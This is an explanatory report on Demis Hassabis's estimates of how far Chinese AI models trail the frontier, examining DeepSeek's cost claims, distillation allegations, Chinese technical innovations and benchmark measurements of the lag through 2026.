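# Demis Hassabis on how far Chinese AI trails the frontier, 2025 to 2026

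## What has Hassabis said about China's distance from the frontier, and when?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who heads Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond*. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put him in charge of the combined laboratory. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He has long aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have.

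All of Hassabis's known figures for China's lag date from before 5 August 2026, when he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, so he gave them while running a direct competitor of the companies he was judging. He became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Hassabis told staff in a memo that he was making the change because AGI was close, according to a news report on the site of the stock exchange operator Euronext.

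The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date, though outsiders can usually compare only those that companies have released. The lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model matching it, usually given in months. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, are public. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies release their models this way, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models and keep the parameters private.

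In the interviews where he gave his figures, Hassabis did not say whether he was counting unreleased models. He knew what Google had in development but presumably not what ByteDance or DeepSeek had, and if he compared Google's unreleased models with their released ones, his estimate of the lag would be too long.

### Google's stake in the comparison

Google sells Gemini in competition with Chinese models, some of which are free to download. In early February 2025, Alphabet said it planned to spend $75 billion on capital expenditure that year, for its cloud business and services such as Gemini (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). If a Chinese start-up could do comparable work for a few million dollars, investors would ask why Alphabet needed to spend so much.

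Hassabis also had Google's place in the rankings to defend. At the beginning of 2025, many people thought Google was trailing OpenAI. When a panel moderator raised this about a year later, Hassabis said he had always been "very confident" of getting back to the top of the leaderboards, according to a transcript published by the newsletter A Letter a Day. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), which draws on Reuters' interviews with people who knew the project, reports that Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025 but fell behind again when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. By August 2026, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it was behind rivals in areas such as coding.

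When Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese models were months behind "the frontier", Google had recently held the lead, and much of that frontier was his own laboratory's work. This was less true by the summer, when a Chinese laboratory six months behind the best American model would have been somewhat less than six months behind Google.

It suited Google for Hassabis to say that DeepSeek had discovered nothing new and that Gemini was the more efficient model. It suited Google much less for him to say that Chinese competitors were only months behind, since customers who hear that may well try the cheaper product. That is some reason to think the small figure is his real opinion, though not a conclusive one, because a close rival is also an excellent argument for spending more.

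### What DeepSeek released, and why share prices fell

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released a general-purpose language model called V3 at the end of December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which was built on V3. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before answering. People could use it for free through DeepSeek's chatbot or download it and run it themselves.

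The reported cost of DeepSeek's model caused more alarm than the model itself. DeepSeek said it had spent $5.6 million on the computing to train it, using older chips from Nvidia, the American company that supplies most AI processors. Technology shares had been rising on the assumption that better models would need ever more of the newest chips, in ever larger data centres, and that only a few very rich companies could pay for them. If $5.6 million was enough, Nvidia might sell fewer chips and its customers might be wasting their money. Investors sold heavily, and an argument began over whether the large technology companies were spending too much on AI infrastructure, as NBC6's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China* describes. The $5.6 million figure was open to challenge from the start, and Hassabis was among those who challenged it.

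He seems to have said little about China in public before this. No figure from him for the lag in 2023 or 2024 has come to light, though he may have given one. Albergotti (2025) published a long interview with him, *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, on 24 January 2025, days after R1 appeared. They discussed chips, data and Google's competitors, but the published version, which Albergotti edited for length, mentions neither China nor DeepSeek.

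### February 2025: praise, and no number

Hassabis discussed DeepSeek's model on 9 February 2025 at an event Google hosted in Paris, the day before the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and AI companies. He called the model "probably the best work I've seen come out of China" and said it showed that the company could do "extremely good engineering" and "changes things on a geopolitical scale". But he also said, "Despite the hype, there's no actual new scientific advance." DeepSeek had used known techniques, he said, and the excitement was "exaggerated a little bit". These quotations come from a CNBC report carried by NBC6.

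The next day he spoke to Bloomberg Television at the summit, this time focusing on cost. He called the idea that DeepSeek had built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He added that DeepSeek seemed to have relied on Western models for distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sun and Mackenzie note that he offered no specifics.

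He does not give a lag in either report, so his remarks in Paris provide no figure for February 2025 to compare with the later ones. His talk of geopolitical change suggests he did not think DeepSeek was years behind, but that is a guess. The phrase "the best work out of China" compares DeepSeek with other Chinese laboratories and leaves open how far it was from American ones.

### December 2025 and January 2026: "months", then "six months"

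No figure has turned up for the spring, summer or autumn of 2025. The earliest is from 4 December, when Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news company Axios, interviewed Hassabis on stage in San Francisco. According to TeamDay's summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he put the lead over China at "months, not years" and said that Chinese laboratories were excellent at following fast but had not shown algorithmic innovation beyond the frontier.

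The evidence for this is thinner than for his later remarks. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), the company's own report of the event, covers his views on AGI and cyberattacks but does not mention China. TeamDay's summary is undated, but it matches the Axios report on the interviewer, the forecast of AGI in 5 to 10 years, and the need for one or two more large breakthroughs, so the two almost certainly describe the same conversation. If TeamDay reports his words accurately, Hassabis was describing China's lag in months about six weeks before the interview that made that phrase well known.

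CNBC's Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach interviewed Hassabis in London for the first episode of their podcast, *The Tech Download*. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) dates the episode to 15 January 2026, and CNBC's written report followed on the 16th. He said Chinese models were closer to the Western frontier than people had thought one or two years earlier, and were perhaps only "a matter of months" behind. The technology site Neowin was among those that repeated the remark. On whether Chinese companies could go past the frontier with something new of their own, he said, "I don't think that's been shown yet."

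Some retellings changed the meaning of Hassabis's estimate. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) has him suggesting that China was months away from closing the gap, which is a much bolder claim than saying its models are months behind. A country whose models trail by six months in 2026 may still trail by six months in 2030 if both sides improve at the same speed. The same article includes an estimate from Lin Junyang, technical lead of the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, who put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American giants within three to five years at under 20%. That estimate is consistent with Chinese models being only months behind. As far as the record shows, Hassabis never said when, or whether, the lag would disappear.

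Hassabis was more exact the following week at the World Economic Forum in Davos. On 20 January he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind, not one or two years behind the frontier". He called ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the most capable of them. He described the West's response to DeepSeek as "a massive overreaction", and repeated that its claims about computing were exaggerated and that Chinese companies had yet to show they could "innovate beyond the frontier". These quotations come from Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a written summary of the broadcast, so the wording may differ slightly from what he said. The six-month figure is more certain, because he also told the Financial Times about six months at Davos.

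Hassabis gave the figure of "about six months" as a spoken estimate, qualified it with "maybe", and offered no method for it. He named no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models) and no pair of models whose release dates could be compared. His estimates for AGI varied over these months, from "perhaps 5 years" in Paris in February 2025 to 5 to 10 years in San Francisco in December. By "about six months" he probably meant more than a few weeks and well under a year, and the estimate doesn't support much more precision than that.

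### What changed between Paris and Davos

The record shows that Hassabis put China's lag at months, having earlier given no figure, and rejected a longer estimate of years. It does not show that he moved from "years" to "months" himself over the course of 2025, because nobody seems to have a quotation in which he puts China years behind. In both January interviews, he mentioned the longer figure as an older opinion that he was correcting, and he did not say whose it was. Stellar Moments likewise contrasts his CNBC remark with a "consensus" that China was years behind. He may well have shared that view in 2023 or 2024.

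Hassabis was not alone in this view. Neowin recalled that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had already said of the Chinese, "They're right there on AI models." Huang had a plainer interest than Hassabis in saying so, because he wanted permission to sell more chips to China, but by January 2026 it was not eccentric to believe that China was only a short way behind.

Hassabis's view of Chinese innovation did not change. In Paris he had found no new science in DeepSeek's model, and in December and twice in January he said that Chinese laboratories had not shown they could invent beyond the frontier. In the CNBC interview, he gave the example of the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. He said in the same interview that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it, and he attributed China's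 lack of such inventions more to a "mentality" than to a shortage of chips.

Hassabis's claim grew much broader, which is easy to miss because his wording changed little. In February 2025 he was describing one model from one company, but eleven months later he was describing a whole country's research and had added a cause. The later claim needs much more evidence than the earlier one, and a single counterexample could seriously weaken it.

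The two halves are also separate claims, and neither implies the other. A laboratory that only copies, but does so quickly, can stay within a few months of the frontier indefinitely, but it can't lead because it needs somebody to copy. Hassabis seems to have seen China in roughly this way, as close behind and likely to stay behind until one of its laboratories produces something on the scale of the transformer.

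### After Davos

No later figure has been found. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis on the need for more international cooperation on safety. He included "China as well, and the Chinese labs" among those who would decide how things went, but did not say how far behind they were.

In July, when he announced his proposal for an American-led body to test frontier models, he said that today's dangerous cyber capabilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present in open-source models within 18 months, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports. This forecast is about when certain dangers might spread beyond any government's control. It does not revise the six-month figure, because it includes threats worse than those of today's models and applies to freely available models from any country.

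The same month, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, which would have been a natural occasion for Hassabis to update his estimate. No comment from him on the lag after that release has been found, though he may have made one.

His most recent long interview was with the Wall Street Journal in October 2026. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) covered it in detail in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The title refers to his AGI forecast shortening from "three to five years" to "two to three years". The article covers AGI, drug discovery, regulation and physics but doesn't mention China's lag, which a Chinese outlet would have had good reason to report. The forecast he changed in 2026 was the one for AGI, and that makes a six-month lag a larger share of the time remaining. It is about a tenth of the roughly five years he allowed in Paris, and a fifth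 of two and a half years, the midpoint of his new forecast.

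## Was he right about DeepSeek's cost and its lack of new science?

Hassabis was right that DeepSeek's famous cost figure covered only the last stage of the work, though DeepSeek had disclosed this about six weeks earlier. The evidence is more mixed for his claims in Paris that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", that Gemini was more efficient, that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, and that it had made no new scientific advance.

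### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The figure appears in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final training run, which produced the released model, and multiplied them by $2, its assumed price for renting one chip for an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning to predict text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
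| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (tuning it to answer users) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The hours are consistent with the rest of DeepSeek's account. With 2,048 chips, the pre-training would take about 54 days, and DeepSeek says it took less than two months.

The dollar figure is much less certain than the number of hours because it depends on the hourly rate. DeepSeek calls the cluster its own, so it presumably did not rent the chips by the hour, and at $4 an hour the same run would cost $11.2 million. Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek says it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains a model with one component changed or removed to find out what that component contributes. The total also excludes salaries. Hassabis's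 remark that the final run is "a fraction of the total cost" therefore follows from DeepSeek's own text, but neither he nor DeepSeek said how large a fraction.

The $5.6 million paid for V3, not for R1, the model that frightened investors. DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost only in September 2025, when Nature published Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to the paper's supplement, R1 took a further 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price. This included 101,000 hours for an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. V3 and R1 together come to $5.87 million, so the final runs for both models still cost less than $6 million. Like the old figure, the new one is incomplete, because the team first tested its approach on a smaller model using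 older A100 chips and the cost table lists only H800 hours.

### Who exaggerated?

DeepSeek did advertise its low costs. The abstract of its report gives the chip-hours for "full training" without mentioning that this excludes research. But the introduction states the exclusion plainly, next to the dollar figure.

Most of the exaggeration came from people who repeated the number without the qualification. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an early academic paper, put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models. BGR reported Hassabis's objection in *Google AI Chief Says DeepSeek's $6 Million Claim Is 'Exaggerated'*, but the same article compared the $5.6 million with the more than $100 million OpenAI spent on training GPT-4, without addressing whether the two sums covered the same things.

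Much the same happened with the R1 figure. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives $300,000 as the cost of making DeepSeek's model, although the article itself adds the roughly $6 million for V3. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* opens with a total of $294,000 and treats it as refuting Anthropic head Dario Amodei's prediction that training a single model could one day cost $100 billion.

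Hassabis's description of the claims as "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" is fair for the headlines but rather harsh for DeepSeek's report.

### Was DeepSeek unusually efficient?

V3 was cheap to train mainly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would need 18 times as many operations, though it would probably be a better model.

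*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar estimate, of about 2.5 million chip-hours against the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. It used scaling laws, the established formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing. The estimate makes DeepSeek's figure believable and supports Hassabis, since a true outlier would have needed far fewer hours than the formulas predict. However, the paper is more positive about DeepSeek than he was, concluding that it followed the known laws but reached an especially favourable position within them through what the paper calls an innovative combination of features.

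*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collected figures for other open models, and compared with them V3 also looks good but not miraculous. These include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Apertus from a group of Swiss public institutions, and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million (H800) |
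| gpt-oss | 5 billion of 120 billion | not given | 2.1 million (H100) |
| Apertus | all 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million (H200) |
| Olmo 3.1 | all 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | about 1.4 million (H100) |

By the same rule of thumb, V3 and Apertus performed a similar number of operations per chip-hour, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and 1.05 × 10¹⁸. V3 needed less than half as many chip-hours because it used about half as many parameters per token. It did this with a mixture-of-experts design, a type of model Google researchers had published on years earlier. The other three models all came out at least seven months after V3, so their makers could have learned from it, and the comparison can't settle how DeepSeek compared with its competitors in February 2025.

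Hassabis's claim that Gemini was more efficient is the hardest to check. "We just don't talk about it very much," he told Bloomberg, and neither Sun and Mackenzie nor BGR report any number from him in support. Testing it properly would require knowing how much computing went into a particular Gemini model, or what it costs Google to run, along with the model's scores. The price Google charges is not enough, because a rich company can sell below cost. The claim is plausible, since Google designs its own AI chips, which Hassabis has said are built to run known kinds of model at maximum efficiency, according to Stellar Moments. But without those figures, there is no good reason to treat it as more than an executive's claim about his own product.

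### Did DeepSeek copy Western models?

Others besides Hassabis suspected distillation in February 2025. Sun and Mackenzie noted that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group tied to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data this way.

During peer review of the Nature paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. In the paper's supplement, they say they trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no machine-generated text. But they concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

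This denial, made in reply to the referees, covered only OpenAI's models, while Hassabis spoke of "Western models". DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check the denial. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, nevertheless told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure but pointed out that other laboratories had got good results from DeepSeek's recipe. If the recipe works without OpenAI's answers, DeepSeek had less reason to use them, though it may still have done so.

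The American government made a much larger accusation in September 2026. In a joint advisory on the distillation of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from those models, using proxy services to get round regional restrictions and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies said that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called the $5.6 million figure misleading, but for a different reason from Hassabis, saying that it omits the value of the distilled data.

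The advisory only weakly supports what Hassabis said about the original R1. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Apart from some of the GPT-4 models, every model on the list came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may mean the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year. But two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may well have good evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but this part of their account is careless.

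Other Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that Chinese developers, including a leading one, trained on the outputs of American models, but they do not prove the covert campaigns that the agencies allege, or anything about DeepSeek.

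The Chinese government's known response came before the advisory. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, its officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne attributes this account to a single American official. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

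The size of the lag depends most on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which nobody seems to have measured. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, counting it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If Washington is right, Chinese laboratories will struggle to take the lead, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from.

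### Is inventing 100 times harder than copying?

By January 2026, Hassabis had extended his remark about DeepSeek to Chinese companies in general, arguing that they have the talent and the engineering but don't invent, mainly because of their research culture. According to Stellar Moments, he compared DeepMind to a "modern-day Bell Labs", a reference to the American telephone company's laboratory where researchers invented the transistor.

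The "100 times" is a figure of speech, but inventing is surely harder than copying. A laboratory that copies knows that the thing can be done, and often roughly how, while the inventor also has to go through all the attempts that fail. In AI, those attempts use up chips, and they are the "prior research" that DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of culture from that of hardware, because researchers who are short of chips can risk fewer failures and will tend to choose safer projects. Alibaba's Lin Junyang based his low estimate of China's chances on the difference in computing infrastructure, TechCentral.ie reports. But Hassabis has some support from Chinese researchers. The Shanghai team that trained on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs,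 according to AsiaOne.

His argument also depends on what Chinese laboratories have produced. One example is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which saves memory. As a transformer writes text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it can refer back to them. These take up a lot of memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's keys and values into one much shorter list and reconstructs them when the model needs them. Moonshot used the method in its Kimi K2 model, and the French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3.

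Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also from 2024, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without it. In DeepSeek's training, the model answered each question 16 times, and each answer's score was compared with the group's:

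advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a set of mathematics problems, reported in the supplement to the Nature paper, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual setting but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's advantages are therefore mostly lower cost and convenience. The Allen Institute used a modified form of GRPO for Olmo 3.

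R1-Zero has the best claim to be a scientific finding. Developers normally teach a model to reason by first showing it worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek skipped that step and rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model began writing longer solutions, checking its work and trying alternatives, and its score on a well-known school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek put some worked examples back in for R1 itself. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web, so only this stage of R1-Zero's training went without worked examples.

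OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, but kept its methods secret. R1-Zero did not take AI past the best existing model, but it showed publicly that such simple rewards could be enough. If Google or OpenAI had already discovered this privately, Hassabis could honestly say it was not new, though outsiders would have no way to verify that.

DeepSeek's sparse attention, released in September 2025, reduces the computation needed for long texts. An ordinary transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes roughly four times the work. DeepSeek added a small component that needs little computation to score the earlier tokens, and the main model then compares each new token only with the highest-scoring ones. Researchers at OpenAI and Google had published other forms of sparse attention years before. Z.AI later used DeepSeek's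 version in its GLM-5 model.

Moonshot's work on optimisers fits Hassabis's description best, because it made a real contribution to an idea that came from elsewhere. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each training step. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, an optimiser that adjusts whole tables of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. Moonshot worked out how to use Muon on very large models and added a correction that kept the training of Kimi K2 stable.

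Several of these methods have spread well beyond the companies that developed them. Sun told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way, and Tunstall said R1 had "kick-started a revolution". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they build their best models, so it is unknown whether they use any of the methods in them. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers were also building products on Chinese open models by July 2026, but that is stronger evidence that the models are good than that their methods are new.

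If "beyond the frontier" means a useful new method that other laboratories then adopt, Hassabis was wrong in January 2026, and his "no actual new scientific advance" was already too strong in February 2025. If it means something on the scale of the transformer, his own example, he was right, because none of the five methods is nearly that important. Multi-head latent attention and sparse attention are improvements to the transformer, and the other three are ways of training it. But hardly any laboratory has produced an advance as large as the transformer. American companies were still building on it almost nine years after Google published it, so the lack of a Chinese equivalent is very weak evidence about Chinese research culture. To support his explanation, Hassabis would have to show that Chinese laboratories produce fewer important ideas than American ones with similar numbers of chips,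 and the reports of his January interviews contain no such comparison.

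## How far behind do measurements put Chinese models?

Most measurements published between late 2025 and December 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American models available at the time. Hassabis's figure of six months is near the middle of that range. The numbers vary mainly because testers chose different tasks, models and dates.

### From a score to a number of months

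A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest leading model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many benchmarks and combines them into one score. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337 on the index. That put it 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first proprietary model to reach that level.

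By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. A lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. Suppose China releases a new best model every four months, each three months behind the frontier at release. It would then be correct to say that China is three months behind at best, seven at worst, or five on average.

### General ability

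Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models using its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since early 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. The newest models in the comparison are from December 2025.

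The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, weighting each field equally.

CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and fits them to the results so that

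chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

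### Hacking ability

Governments pay particular attention to cyber capabilities because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can run models with today's best hacking abilities and no safeguards.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

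UK AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Together, these results give UK AISI's estimate of a four to seven month lag. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

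CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, although UK AISI found this only for the narrow tasks. Their agreement is useful because CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead.

UK AISI warned that Chinese models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The 6-7 month estimate is at the long end of UK AISI's range, but Epoch used different tests, so it does not prove that the lag had grown since July.

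| Measured by | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | around the end of 2025 | Chinese models, general ability, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
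| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | about 3 months |

In November 2026, Ahmed (2026) gave a longer figure, a lag of "up to nine months", in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The headline gives export controls (American limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China), problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation as causes. It describes what may happen, and no known measurement from that autumn shows a nine-month lag. The figure is better treated as a forecast of unknown origin than as an alternative to Raschka's three months.

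### The lag when Hassabis said six months

Several measurements come close to January 2026, and most of them are longer than Hassabis's "about six months".

According to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, by the end of that year. By Epoch's rule, the lag was therefore about nine months on 20 January 2026, when Hassabis gave his figure to Bloomberg. But this result is sensitive to small changes in the scores. Epoch's scores at the time put DeepSeek-V3.2 about two points below o3. In Epoch's May 2026 scores, the gap was only 0.8 points, which counts as a tie under the one-point rule and would make the lag shorter. A week after Hassabis spoke, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored between o3 and GPT-5, putting it between six and nine months behind.

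Epoch's May study covered open-weight models from January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. Epoch used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as caught up unless the older model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

CAISI's nearest test was of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI did not state a lag in months, but its scores allow a rough comparison with Claude Opus 4, released five and a half months before Kimi K2 Thinking, and GPT-5, released three months before.

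| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software | 56.2% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 93.1% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five and a half months behind on software and hacking, but it was not behind on this mathematics test.

METR, an American non-profit, estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls this the model's time horizon. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, METR gave the November 2025 version of Kimi K2 a time horizon of 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than eight months older.

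Hassabis's estimate was reasonable for January 2026, but it probably understated the gap slightly, and by more on long practical tasks. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, denied at Davos that week that China was behind the West at all. That view suited his company's interests, since Mistral competes with the American laboratories and publishes open-weight models, as the leading Chinese companies do. None of the broad measurements supports his claim, though some mathematics scores do.

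### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few weeks many people thought China had caught up. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's main index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

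Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which quotes him, put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline.

Raschka calculated that K3 lagged by 95 days. Someone looking at the main Artificial Analysis ranking could easily conclude that the lag was a matter of weeks, because only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were ahead of K3 and, by Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been available for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3. The difference comes partly from the choice of index. Raschka used a separate one that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time, on which an American model had reached K3's level about three months earlier. He also counted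 from the day the parameters became public, which Moonshot had planned for up to 11 days after the announcement.

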